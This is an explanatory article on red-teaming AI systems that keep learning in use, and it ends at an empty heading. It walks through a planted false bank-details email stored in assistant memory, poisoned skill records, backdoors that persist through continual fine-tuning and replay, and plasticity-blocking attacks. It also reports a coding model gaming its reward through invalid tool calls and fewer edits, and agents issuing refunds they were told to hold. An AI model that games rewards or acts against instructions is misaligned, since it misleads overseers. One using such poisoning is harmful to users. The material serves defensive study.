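# Red-teaming continually learning AI systems to discover emerging threats

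## Systems that keep learning, and what it means to red-team them

Red-teaming means attacking or stressing a system, with permission, to find its failures before others do. A continually learning system is an AI system whose later behaviour depends on what it encounters in use. It may keep notes about its users, gain new tools, or be trained further on how people reacted to its answers. Red-teaming such a system takes more than one round, because the version people use in June may differ from the one testers attacked in January. The work also includes revising the list of threats defenders prepare for, based on what the attacks revealed.

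An early public failure involved Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit released on Wednesday 23 March 2016. By Friday, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, was apologising for its offensive tweets, according to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016). In the apology, reproduced in the University of Texas case study *A.I. & Trust* (Ethics Unwrapped, 2025), Lee said that before the launch Microsoft had implemented filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. Within a day of the launch, some Twitter users mounted what he called a coordinated attack on a vulnerability. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours of release, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

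Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that users asked Tay to repeat phrases, which Tay then added to its own vocabulary. A tester can check at any time whether a bot echoes abuse on request. But if the bot keeps a phrase and later uses it with somebody else, it has changed, and no tester could have found the phrase in it before an attacker put it there. The public record does not show how much of Tay's abuse was repeated on request and how much was learned, so Tay is better evidence that careful testing can overlook a hostile crowd than it is evidence about learning.

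### State, experience and the update rule

One formula describes every continually learning system:

next state = U(present state, experience)

The *state* at a given moment is everything in the system that can change and affects behaviour: its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how strongly one part of a neural network influences another), memory, tools and stored instructions. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the state that testers can examine, compare and restore. The *experience* is the input the system receives between one state and the next, such as conversations, documents, emails, the output of tools, or signs that a user liked an answer. The *update rule*, *U*, turns the present state and the new experience into the next state. It can include people and procedures as well as algorithms. For example, if a company tests each retrained model and discards the bad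 ones, that check is part of *U*.

An outside attacker can seldom edit the state directly, but controls some of the experience that the update rule uses to change it. A *learning channel* is one route by which experience changes the state, such as a memory write or a retraining run.

Some writers define "continual learning" more narrowly. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, defines it as updating a model's weights from deployment, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* doesn't count a chatbot's memory as learning because it is a separate database that the model consults. This distinction is reasonable when asking how capable models can become, but it is less useful in security, where a false note that the model reads before every answer can do as much damage as an altered weight. The definition used here therefore includes models with frozen weights and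 a lasting memory.

### The learning channels

The channels differ in what they leave behind, how long it stays and how many people it reaches.

| Channel | What persists | For how long | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on data from use | New weights, or a small trained addition to the old ones | Until the developer deploys or restores another checkpoint | Everyone using that model, or one organisation if it trained its own version |
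| Weight changes during use | Altered weights in all or part of the model | Until a reset or a later update overwrites them | One user or all of them, depending on the design |
| Stored memory | Notes on facts, preferences and projects | Until an edit, a deletion, a reset or an expiry date | Usually one account or one project |
| Tools and skills | Connected apps, sign-ins, scheduled tasks, saved procedures | Until someone removes them or the access expires | Usually one account, plus anyone who takes a shared copy |
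| Provider updates | A new model, default setting or update rule | Until the provider's next change | Every user whom the provider includes |

The clearest product example of retraining comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on its customers' behaviour; Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model receives numerical rewards and training adjusts its weights to favour whatever earned them. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from interactions with the current checkpoint and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the result and, if nothing has become much worse, deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours. In live comparisons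 on Composer 1.5, the edits that stayed in customers' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Every customer whose requests go to the new checkpoint gets these modest gains, and would also get any fault it had.

Other companies now sell tools for doing something similar. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 17 November 2026) reports that Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, lets customers apply reinforcement learning to supported models with their organisation's own data. Experts can also rate records of what an agent did, and the next round of improvement uses those ratings. Each improved version then becomes the baseline for the next comparison. If a team compares each version only with the one before it, the system could become slightly less safe at every step without any comparison showing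 a large drop.

Changing weights during use is still mainly a research subject. In Google's Titans design, as Transformer explains, a small memory module updates its own weights in real time when it receives surprising input, while the large core model stays frozen. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published on 27 October 2026, proposes an offline phase for learning. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* gives the steps. While awake, the model holds new information in fast, temporary components. During "sleep" it takes no input, moves that information into previously dormant parts of the network, and clears the temporary components. It then generates practice data, filters it and trains on what is left. In a test on a series of languages new to the model, its performance on the earlier languages hardly fell as it learned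 later ones.

Memory works differently because the weights don't change. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, saves short topic files during a conversation, and the next conversation can use them. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories made from it, although users can delete those individually or reset everything. Each project has its own memory, but the rest of the account can draw on it unless the user separates the two. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes one memory shared by the chatbot and Cowork, an agent that carries out longer tasks, so a sentence from a chat can influence a document the agent writes weeks later.

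OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT's memory is updated more than once. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2024 version wrote memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on many past chats without anyone asking. The 2026 version relies on that process and also rewrites entries as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. (OpenAI's dreaming changes stored notes, unlike the "dreaming" stage of Google's sleep method, which changes weights.) The move to background synthesis gives red teams more to search, because any remark in an old chat may now end up in memory.

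Tools and skills change what a system can do with what it reads. A skill here is a saved procedure, in code or in written instructions, that an agent can reuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) records that on 25 August ChatGPT gained scheduled tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives or a Slack channel changes, and a browser that works on websites where the user has signed in and may stay signed in for later tasks. A stranger's email can now start a task, though actions that need approval wait for the user. Users can also share a scheduled task, which gives the recipient an independent copy to customise, so a badly written instruction can spread from one account to another. A provider or a user made these additions, but an agent that writes and stores its own skills can add to what it can do without anyone choosing each addition.

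Provider updates fit the formula less neatly, because a provider may replace the state, or U itself, for reasons unrelated to anything the system encountered in use. They belong on the list because they also leave a tester with results that describe an earlier system. Some of these changes are public. When Anthropic announced the shared memory, members of business accounts had to turn memory on themselves; it is now on by default for members of most organisations created since 31 October 2026. But a changelog covers only what a provider decides to announce, and outsiders can't easily judge how much else has changed. Search Engine Journal expects the problem to grow if Google ships the sleep method, because a model's knowledge would then change on a cycle with no release to announce.

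### What is in use in late 2026

Memory is the channel most people encounter. OpenAI built its 2026 system for hundreds of millions of users, and Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported that free accounts would get the background process for the first time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported that Anthropic opened Claude's memory to free users in March. It is now on by default for individual plans. Connected tools and scheduled tasks are also ordinary consumer features.

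The weights of released models have mostly stayed frozen. By early December 2026, the developers of the leading general-purpose chatbots had not announced a released model whose weights change as people talk to it. Google Research wrote in late October that deployed language models "remain largely static". Shopify, which built a loop to feed production experience back into its own assistant, likewise starts from the premise that a user's correction does not by itself improve a frontier model's next response. Cursor's Composer is a partial exception because its weights do change through use, but in batches, with a test before each release.

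Laboratories face commercial pressure to go further. Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and argues that laboratories waste what their models could learn from that work. Transformer quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The obstacles are partly technical and partly a matter of trust. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists what a team would need before letting a deployed model routinely alter itself, including data quality, privacy, protection against poisoning, and a way to roll back changes. A red team can test several of these.

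### The vocabulary of attack

A *threat model* is a written account of who or what could cause harm, by which route, under which conditions and with what effect. Tay's might have included an entry saying that a coordinated group of Twitter users could use public conversation to make the bot post abuse under Microsoft's name if it reused what people told it. Lee accepted responsibility for not foreseeing this possibility. An *emerging threat* is a route to harm that is missing from the current threat model, or that became possible only after the system changed.

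*Poisoning* means feeding a system content that it learns from, so that its later behaviour serves the attacker. The content may enter a training set, or enter memory as an innocent-looking fact. *Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in content the system reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the system treats them as commands. The effect of an injection can end with the session. But if the injection causes the system to save something, it becomes a means of poisoning, and its effect can appear long after the hostile page is gone.

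The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the aim, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which attempts were counted and what the aim was. Suppose testers try 50 times to plant a false note. The system stores the note 40 times, and in 10 of those cases the note changes an answer in a later session. The success rate for storage is 80%. The success rate for changing a later answer is 20% of all attempts, or 25% of the attempts in which the note was stored. Reporting only one of these figures could mislead some readers.

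Harm can also come without an attacker. *Drift* is a change in a system's behaviour over time, whether or not anyone intended it. Jackson and colleagues give two examples from Composer. Composer's training process at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written, and it made edits less often. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

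*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of old abilities as a model learns new ones. The same weights store many things, so adjusting them for a new task disturbs the rest. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the remedies into three groups: replaying old data, limiting how far important weights can move, and adding fresh capacity for new skills. Refusing dangerous requests is also a trained behaviour, so further training can weaken it. Testers can guard against this with a *regression set*, a fixed collection of past attacks and harmless requests that they rerun after every change.

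### One test, many states

A *one-off test* examines a system in a single state, usually the state at release. This is reasonable for a product that never changes. But if a model's weights keep changing, an evaluation before release shows only what the model could do on the day of the test, according to an opinion column in Mint. Systems with memory already have this problem, though the column describes it as a future one. A tester who opens a new account examines the system with an empty memory, which a customer of two years no longer has.

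The number of possible states grows quickly. If each update could follow any of ten kinds of experience, six updates would allow a million histories. Many of these would lead to similar behaviour, but a tester cannot know in advance which ones. The system can also change during testing. At Cursor's fastest pace, a week-long evaluation would finish about 33 checkpoints after the one it began with.

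More testing of the release version would not solve this, because the sequence of states is not fixed in advance. Users respond to what the system does, and the update rule then changes the system based on their responses. An attacker can join in at any point, watch the effect, and choose the next input accordingly. To learn how the system will behave for later users, a red team therefore has to attack the update rule as well as the state, by supplying experience over time and examining how the system changes.

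## Writing the first threat model

An attack on the update rule begins when someone gives the system experience to learn from. The first threat model therefore records, for each learning channel, who can write to it, what share of its input they control, how long the effects last, whom they reach, and whether anyone can undo them. Writing to a channel includes influencing it indirectly, so a stranger whose email ends up in a stored summary counts as a writer.

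The example here is an imagined assistant at a company with 200 employees. It reads mail and shared files, keeps notes for each employee and each team, and turns records of finished tasks into reusable skills. An outside provider supplies the underlying model, which the company trains further once a month on staff ratings of its answers. The weights stay fixed between these monthly runs, so the table needs no row for weight changes during use.

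| Channel | Who can write to it | Share of the input | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal notes | The employee; anyone whose email or file the assistant summarises | Small overall, but possibly everything on one topic | Until someone edits or deletes the note | One employee | Mostly, if the deletion also covers summaries made from the note |
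| Team notes | Team members; outside partners who share files | Varies; one busy partner can dominate a project | Until someone edits or deletes the note | The whole team | Partly; colleagues may already have acted on the note |
| Learned skills | Anyone who can influence the record of a task | One record may be enough to produce a skill | Until someone removes the skill | Everyone who uses the skill library | Partly; the skill may have changed other files |
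| Monthly retraining | Employees who rate answers; whoever prepares the data | 0.5% per employee if all rate equally; up to all of it for whoever prepares the data | Until the company restores an older checkpoint, and possibly through later training | All 200 employees | Yes, at the cost of everything learned since |
| Provider updates | The provider and its suppliers | All of it | Until the provider's next change | Every customer | Only if the provider still offers the old version |

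The people who can write content that reaches an agent usually outnumber its account holders. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), a paper on prompt injection in always-on assistants, defines its attacker as "untrusted-but-admitted", meaning someone whose content reaches the agent through a route that the owner switched on, but whom the owner does not personally trust. Its examples include a participant in a group chat, the sender of an email, the author of a web page, the source of an imported memory and the publisher of a third-party skill. Some of the paper's scenarios work only if the owner has also enabled features such as a scheduler or unrestricted outbound connections. A threat model should therefore record the configuration it describes, because a change such as turning on scheduled tasks may make it out of date.

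An attacker can influence a skill library indirectly. In *SkillJack* (2026), the attacker cannot change the library or the code that extracts skills, and can only get a poisoned record into the pool of past experience. If the system accepts that record and derives a skill from it, the system moves the attacker's influence into a separately stored procedure. Everyone who can write to the task records therefore counts as a writer to the skill library.

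*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, gives a similar list of writers and makes trust in each one depend on the purpose. A company may trust a tool to report the weather but not to store a standing instruction. The survey also counts the component that summarises and merges memories as a writer, and treats it as only partly trusted. A summary can drop the source of a claim, so an outsider's assertion then looks like any other note.

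The share of input is harder to estimate, and a company-wide average can mislead. A supplier's email is a tiny fraction of what the office assistant reads in a month, but it may be all the assistant has read about that supplier's bank details. Ratings are also uneven. If ten enthusiasts each supply 5% of all ratings, someone who takes over one of their accounts controls 5% of the training signal instead of 0.5%.

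Undoing a change is often more work than making it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that removing a malicious skill leaves in place any entries it wrote to the instruction files that an agent reads at startup. Deleting a false fact can leave copies in logs, summaries, search indexes and skills. Only 27 of the works in *Always-On Agents* offered any way to roll a change back. Restoring a checkpoint is also risky, because an agent that has lost its record of a payment may send the payment again. The last column of the table should therefore cover both the system's state and what the system has already done in the world.

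The survey limits its requirements to state that is both lasting and consequential. It treats short-lived state as disposable, since a wrong preference or an old plan can be overwritten. The same two criteria are a practical way to decide which rows to work on first. For the office assistant, the note about a supplier's bank details comes well before the note about somebody's preferred font.

Each dangerous row then becomes one or more entries in the threat model. An entry for team notes might read, "An outsider posing as a supplier (who) emails a false change of bank details (route) while the assistant is set to summarise mail into team notes (condition). Weeks later, the assistant prepares a payment to the wrong account for a colleague who never saw the email (effect)."

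### Kloft and Laskov's four steps

An entry like this describes an attack without giving any idea of how much effort it would take. For one simple learning system, Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked the effort out exactly. Their system watches web traffic, learns what normal requests look like, and raises an alarm when a request looks unusual. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in the journal version, recommend the same four steps for any quantitative security analysis of a learning algorithm:

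1. **Formalise the learning and the attack.** Write down the update rule, the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and which data the attacker can influence.
2. **State the attacker's constraints.** These may include a maximum share of the traffic, a maximum number of inputs, or a number of false alarms beyond which somebody would notice.
3. **Find the best attack** within those constraints, by proof or by numerical optimisation.
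4. **Bound its gain.** Calculate how far the best attack can get, or the least effort that it needs.

The bound is valuable because it also covers attacks that nobody has tried. Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments alone cannot establish security, since security concerns what could happen as well as what happens on average. They also doubt that any analysis could cover every attack in every circumstance, so they analyzed one attack on one algorithm.

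Their detector treats each web request as a point in space. It stores a centre *c*, the average of *n* earlier points, and accepts a new point *x* if *x* lies within a fixed distance *r* of the centre. Accepted points go into the average, while rejected points raise an alarm and have no effect on the centre. The attacker wants to drag the centre towards a particular malicious request, which initially lies outside the accepted region, until the detector accepts it.

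The attacker can add new data but cannot edit existing data. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current centre, following an old rule of computer security that a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret. The assumption is fairly realistic here, because anyone who can eavesdrop on the same traffic can calculate nearly the same centre.

### A fixed window and an unlimited memory

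Normal traffic changes with the time of day and with the software in use, so a practical detector gives old data less weight or forgets it. In the simplest version with a fixed window of *n* points, each accepted point replaces one copy of the current average:

new *c* = *c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*

The centre moves by (*x* − *c*)/*n*, and the detector rejects any *x* more than *r* from the centre. The attacker's best choice is therefore a point on the edge of the accepted region, on the line from the centre to the target, which moves the centre by *r*/*n*. The accepted region moves with the centre, so the next point can be slightly further out and move the centre by the same distance again. After *i* attack points, the centre has moved *i*/*n* radii (the paper's Theorem 3). Discarding a random old point gives the same result on average (Theorem 4).

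With unlimited memory the average includes every point so far, and each new one counts for less. The first attack point moves the centre by *r*/(*n* + 1), the next by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. In radii, the total after *i* points is

1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)

Each term is smaller than the area under the curve 1/*x* over the unit interval that ends at its denominator. The sum is therefore less than ln(*n* + *i*) − ln(*n*), which equals ln(1 + *i*/*n*). This is Theorem 2, and the bound is very close to the true sum for large *n*. Solving for *i* shows that a shift of *D* radii takes at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points.

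Suppose *n* is 1,000 and the attacker needs a shift of 3 radii. This takes 3,000 points against the fixed window and 1,000 × (e³ − 1), or about 19,000, against unlimited memory. A shift of 5 radii takes 5,000 and about 147,000 points, respectively.

A window that drops its oldest point is easier to attack than the averaging version, although Kloft and Laskov treat the two as essentially equivalent because progress is linear in both. The oldest points lie behind the moving centre, so dropping them pushes the centre further forward. By the recurrence, an attacker needs about 1,700 points to move the centre the same 3 radii.

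With unlimited memory, after a million requests, a genuine shift in how customers use the site moves the centre just as slowly as an attack would. Researchers in continual learning call this the *stability–plasticity trade-off*. Stability is the ability to keep what a system has already learned, plasticity is the ability to learn something new, and increasing one usually reduces the other. In the detector, a single number, *n*, sets both. A larger *n* slows the centre's response to both attacks and real changes in customer behaviour, because the update rule doesn't distinguish between them.

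### When the attacker controls only part of the traffic

The calculations so far let the attacker send all the traffic. On a busy site, honest visitors keep sending requests too, and these pull the centre back. Let *v* be the attacker's share, and let the honest points average out at the original centre. When the centre has already moved *D* radii, a hostile point moves it forward by 1/*n* radii, and an honest one moves it back by *D*/*n* on average. The expected change per request is

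[*v* − (1 − *v*)*D*]/*n*

This is positive at first, shrinks as *D* grows, and reaches zero when *D* = *v*/(1 − *v*), where the honest traffic cancels out the attack. By Theorem 9, the expected shift after *i* requests of both kinds is *v*/(1 − *v*) multiplied by 1 − (1 − (1 − *v*)/*n*)^*i*. The multiplier stays below one, so the expected shift never passes *v*/(1 − *v*) (Corollary 10).

If the attacker sends 5% of requests, the limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05 radii. If *n* is 1,000, the expected shift reaches 94% of that limit within 3,000 requests, of which about 150 are hostile. Continuing the attack after that adds almost nothing to the shift. An attacker with full control would move the centre 3 radii in the same number of requests.

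This result depends on an assumption that Kloft and Laskov themselves call artificial, namely that the detector always learns from honest points. In reality, as the accepted region moves away, some honest requests fall outside it. The detector rejects them, they stop pulling the centre back, and the attacker's effective share rises. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit, *α*, on the share of honest requests that the detector may reject. If false alarms exceed it, the operators restore a safe state and switch learning off for a while. The ceiling on the expected shift then becomes

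[*v* + *α*(1 − *v*)]/[(1 − *v*)(1 − *α*)]

With a 5% share and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, this comes to 0.058 radii, barely more than before. The protection therefore requires both a steady supply of honest traffic and someone who watches the alarms.

### Tests on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the analysis on 2,950 ordinary requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 attack samples of 20 types that they generated with a penetration-testing toolkit. They trained a detector on 250 requests and had it discard the old point nearest to each new one. When the attacker had full control of this detector, the attack progressed linearly, as predicted, at about half the speed given by the simple formula. None of the attacks needed to inject more points than 35% of the number in the original training set.

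They then calculated the share of traffic that each type of attack would need against a detector trained on 1,000 requests. The shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. For one attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, they simulated the whole process at several shares of traffic. The attack failed when the attacker sent 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

The real attacks lay much closer to normal traffic than the one in the worked example, needing shifts of only 0.06 to 0.18 radii rather than 3. At that distance, unlimited memory hardly helps. With *n* at 1,000 and full control, an attacker needs 180 points to produce a shift of 0.18 radii against a fixed window and about 197 against unlimited memory. Nearly all the protection came from the limit on the attacker's share. The evidence comes from one site's traffic and a very simple learner, and the close match between 15.2% and the simulated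 result rests on a single type of attack. Even so, few poisoning studies predict a threshold and then find it at the predicted value.

The result applies only partly to the office assistant. Monthly retraining resembles the detector in that many people contribute and honest ratings can dilute hostile ones. But nobody has proved a ceiling like *v*/(1 − *v*) for training a large language model on ratings, so the 5% held by one hijacked account could matter more or less than it does in the detector. Stored notes differ because the assistant doesn't average what they say about, for example, a supplier's bank details, and one false note can decide the answer if no other note contradicts it. The table is therefore more useful if it also marks, beside each share, whether honest input on that channel counteracts hostile input.

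### Hidden behaviour that survives later training

An attacker can shift a detector's decision boundary to get one bad request accepted. Continued learning also gives attackers goals that would make no sense against a model that has stopped training, such as planting a hidden behaviour that later training doesn't remove.

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in a picture; on other inputs the model works normally. In a model that keeps learning, an ordinary backdoor tends to wear off through catastrophic forgetting, just as useful skills can. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three established types of backdoor in an image classifier during the first of five tasks. They measured each backdoor's success rate as the share of triggered test images that received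 the attacker's label. With one learning method, the success rates averaged 73 to 75% over the five tasks and fell significantly as training went on. On one example image tracked across tasks, all three backdoors stopped working after a few new tasks.

However, the weights do not all change equally. Guo and colleagues found that the neurons most important to the first task changed by 0.05 on average during later training, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. A backdoor stored in those stable parts lasted much longer.

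Guo and colleagues considered two attackers. The first never sees the data but tampers with the shared training code that calculates the model's errors, and the altered code then runs during every task. The second controls the training of a single task and has no part in any later one, which makes it the stricter test of persistence. The second attacker's success rate averaged about 90% across six learning methods, three small image datasets and two network designs, and never fell below 82%. They also tested a text classifier built on BERT, an older language model. The success rate averaged 93.4% over ten tasks and was still 85% at the last one.

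Generative language models show a similar pattern, at least at small sizes. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They then trained each model as an innocent user might, first on clean examples of the task the attacker had targeted (judging whether a film review was positive) and then on programming and mathematics. After the clean examples, a simple backdoor still worked on 70% of triggered inputs in the smallest model, 4% in the middle one and none in the largest, where it had worked on only 46% to begin with. A backdoor designed to persist worked on 99 to 100% in all three models, even after the training on programming and mathematics.

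Cui and colleagues' most useful finding for defenders is that replaying old data, one of the usual remedies for forgetting, can also preserve a backdoor. In the largest model, training on programming and mathematics without replay cut the persistent backdoor's success rate to 67%. When they replayed clean film reviews, which contained no triggers, the rate went back up to 100%, while accuracy on the reviews rose from 81% to 88%. The attack had tied the backdoor to the same weight changes that improve the original task, so practising the task also preserved the backdoor. Freezing part of the model, which is also meant to protect useful skills, had the same effect on the backdoor and reduced accuracy on programming from 46% to 10%.

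For the office assistant, this adds an entry about suppliers and contractors. Someone with access to the base model, the training code or one month's training run could plant a behaviour that survives the following months of training. An outsider who can only send emails is much less likely to manage this, since both studies gave the attacker far more access. Relying on the next month's training to undo a suspicious run would be a mistake, particularly if the company uses replay.

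We don't know how far the numbers apply to large models. The largest model in either study had 1.5 billion weights, the replay comparison used one model, and Cui and colleagues' backdoor only made the model give a stock refusal. The training sequences were also short. Neither study followed a backdoor through more than ten tasks, while Cursor's Composer, at its fastest pace, goes through ten checkpoints in about two days.

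### Spoiling what the system could learn later

An attacker might also want to stop a system from learning something its owners will try to teach it later. Most earlier attacks on continual learning tried to make models forget, which is an attack on stability. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) studies attacks on plasticity and calls the manipulated data "learning blockers". Its example is a cancer detection system that has to learn new types of cancer as researchers discover them. An attacker who corrupts one round of training could stop the system from learning to recognise a type introduced in the next round.

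Kluss and Bunzel tested six attacks on three continual learning methods in 4,480 runs, half of them unattacked for comparison. The models learned to recognise ten kinds of image, one per round. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The attacks fall into four groups by what the attacker changed.

| What the attacker changed | Effect on the kind of image under attack |
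|---|---|
| All the labels in an earlier round | Accuracy fell by up to 62 percentage points on MNIST, and by up to 40% on CIFAR-10 |
| All the images in an earlier round | Accuracy fell by up to 60 percentage points on MNIST; results on CIFAR-10 depended on the learning method |
| Small changes to images in an earlier round | Mixed results: some accuracies fell slightly, and others rose |
| Small changes to images in the same round | Accuracy fell to nearly zero in most cases |

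The last row has the most dramatic numbers but is the least novel, because it shows ordinary poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the images the model is supposed to learn from. In the other three groups, the attacker corrupted only the earlier round and the later data was clean, so only these groups test whether an attacker can spoil future learning.

Among those three, the crude attacks worked and the subtle ones mostly did not. Changing every label in a round did serious damage, but anyone who looked at a few examples would see pictures of a 2 labelled 9. The small changes were hard to see and altered fewer than half of the images in a round on average, but they only weakly affected later learning. In one version, a learning method called iCaRL became more accurate on five of the eight later rounds. The more successful of the two versions reduced later accuracy by up to about 10%,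 but it also cut accuracy on the altered round by up to 70%, which a team that tested each round after training would probably notice. Kluss and Bunzel describe learning blockers as difficult to detect, but their results do not yet show one that is both hard to spot and reliably harmful to later learning.

The relabelling attacks may also be weaker evidence about plasticity than the name suggests. A model that has learned to call a 2 a 9 has to overcome that error before it can learn what a real 9 looks like, which may be a conflict over one label and not a general loss of the ability to learn. The attack that replaced the images did most harm on MNIST when the corrupt round came first and the affected digit came much later, so the damage could appear long after anyone would think to check that round.

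Unlike the models in this set-up, large language models seldom learn one category at a time. An attacker would also rarely control a whole round of training, and a general-purpose model already knows something about most of what its owners will want to teach it. The closest match in the office is a small, specialised training run. Suppose the company plans to teach the assistant a new type of contract in March, and a contractor who prepares February's data mislabels similar documents. The assistant might then learn poorly in March even though that month's examples are good.

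Nobody has demonstrated this on a large model, so the entry belongs in the first threat model as a possibility, with a note that the evidence is thin, until later tests confirm it or rule it out. A blocked update looks much like an ordinary training failure, so without this entry the company would probably blame the March data, replace it, and train again from the same damaged checkpoint.

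## Setting up an exercise that runs over time

Each entry in the threat model is a prediction that something the system takes in now will change what it does later. The red team therefore has to keep testing the system in later sessions, and by then it has learned many other things. The team can separate the attack's effect from the effects of this other learning by running two copies of the system side by side and attacking only one.

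### The paired-copy design

In one entry, an outsider posing as a supplier emails the office assistant, falsely saying that the supplier's bank details have changed. The exercise for this entry has seven steps.

1. Save a checkpoint. It should hold the model version, notes, skills, scheduled tasks and stored instructions, and the testers should save the update rule's settings and the contents of the test mailbox with it. Both copies then start from the same point, so an earlier difference between them cannot explain the result.
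2. Copy the system twice, with separate notes, mailboxes and files. Separate stores stop the attack from leaking into the comparison copy.
3. Attack one copy by the route in the threat model. The other receives a routine email of similar length from the same supplier, which rules out the possibility that any extra message would have had the same effect.
4. Give both copies the same ordinary work in the same order. If both get worse at preparing payments, the cause is drift and not the attack.
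5. Let both continue to learn, including any background merging of notes. This rules out an effect that would have vanished at the next update.
6. Probe both at intervals fixed in advance, for example by asking for a payment to the supplier on behalf of a colleague who never saw the email. Fixed dates stop testers from picking the moment when the effect looks largest.
7. Restore the checkpoint for the next run, or delete both copies, so that nothing carries over.

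If the provider can replace the underlying model without notice, the two copies should run during the same hours, so that a replacement affects both.

Giving both copies the same work is difficult because once the attacked copy starts to answer differently, its users would respond differently too. Testers can replay recorded messages, which keeps the input identical and measures the direct effect of the attack, but recorded colleagues can't object to a wrong account number. Simulated colleagues can object, but the two copies then have different experiences, so the later difference between them partly reflects those reactions as well as the attack's direct effect. The team should choose between replay and simulation before the exercise starts.

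Scoring can also go wrong when an agent acts too early. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tests agents with "plant" episodes, in which a simulated user mentions a fact and forbids the agent to act on it yet, and later "probe" episodes, in which the agent needs that fact. In early trials, some agents issued refunds during the plant episode, and the probe counted as a success because the refund was already in the database. The researchers now count a probe as a success only if the required change happens during that probe. They also check that the fact appears nowhere in the probe's input or the initial database. A red team needs both safeguards, and should record a premature refund separately, since it is a harm but isn't evidence of lasting memory.

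*Is this machine playing?* (2026) used a comparison of this kind to isolate the effect of one learned technique. Agents explored a world of blocks for 30 hours and kept notes on what they learned, including how to break up a rock to make extra blocks. The researchers erased every mention of that technique from one agent's notes, then compared the edited agent with its intact counterpart over five one-hour runs on each of four goals. The edited agent built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other three goals did not change. The result comes from one chosen agent, but red teams can use the same method after a successful attack by deleting the planted note from another copy of the agent and probing again. If the wrong payments continue, the attack has reached some other part of the agent's state.

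### When the test teaches the system

The system being tested can learn from every probe. If a tester asks the assistant for the supplier's account number, the assistant may save its answer, and the false number then appears in two notes instead of one. If the tester remarks that the number looks wrong, the assistant may correct the planted note and end the attack. The assistant may also learn to handle a repeated test question without becoming safer in general.

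Asking both copies the same question doesn't cancel this out, because the question can reinforce a false note only in the copy that has one.

One remedy is to probe disposable copies. On each probe date, testers duplicate both systems, question the duplicates with learning switched on, and then delete them, so the originals are never exposed to the question. Little realism is lost, because the duplicates behave as they would in use. However, real colleagues do ask about suppliers' accounts, and the assistant learns from that, so the ordinary work should include some natural questions of this kind. The larger difficulty is that testers must be able to copy each system's whole state. Those who can't may have to prepare a separate account for each probe date, and the accounts will differ slightly.

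Testers can use fewer resources by switching off writes to the agent's memory. *EvoDisco* (2026), which studies agents that reorganise their own memories, uses this method for its final tests. The agents can still retrieve what they have stored, but cannot add to it or rearrange it. Testers therefore can't observe the update rule at work, and would miss an attack that renews itself, such as a note that the agent copies into a new entry whenever it reads it. Freezing memory also doesn't stop the agent from sending an email or making a payment during the probe.

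A third remedy is to keep some tests unseen until they are needed. The FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, asks manufacturers how they will keep test data away from the people developing a model, and how they will prevent bias if they reuse that data. The second concern applies to red teams because developers can tune a system to a familiar test even when the system has never learned from it. But each question can be used unseen only once, and a new question in March may be harder than the one used in February. Writing a large pool of questions in advance and assigning them to dates at random reduces this problem. Asking even an unseen question changes the system's state, so this remedy works best alongside one of the others.

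For most memory attacks, the main results should come from disposable copies with memory writes left on, and a few unseen questions can check for tuning. If the team can't make copies, it can at least measure the contamination from probing by leaving one pair unprobed until the final date and comparing it with a pair that has answered questions throughout.

### Choices to make before the first run

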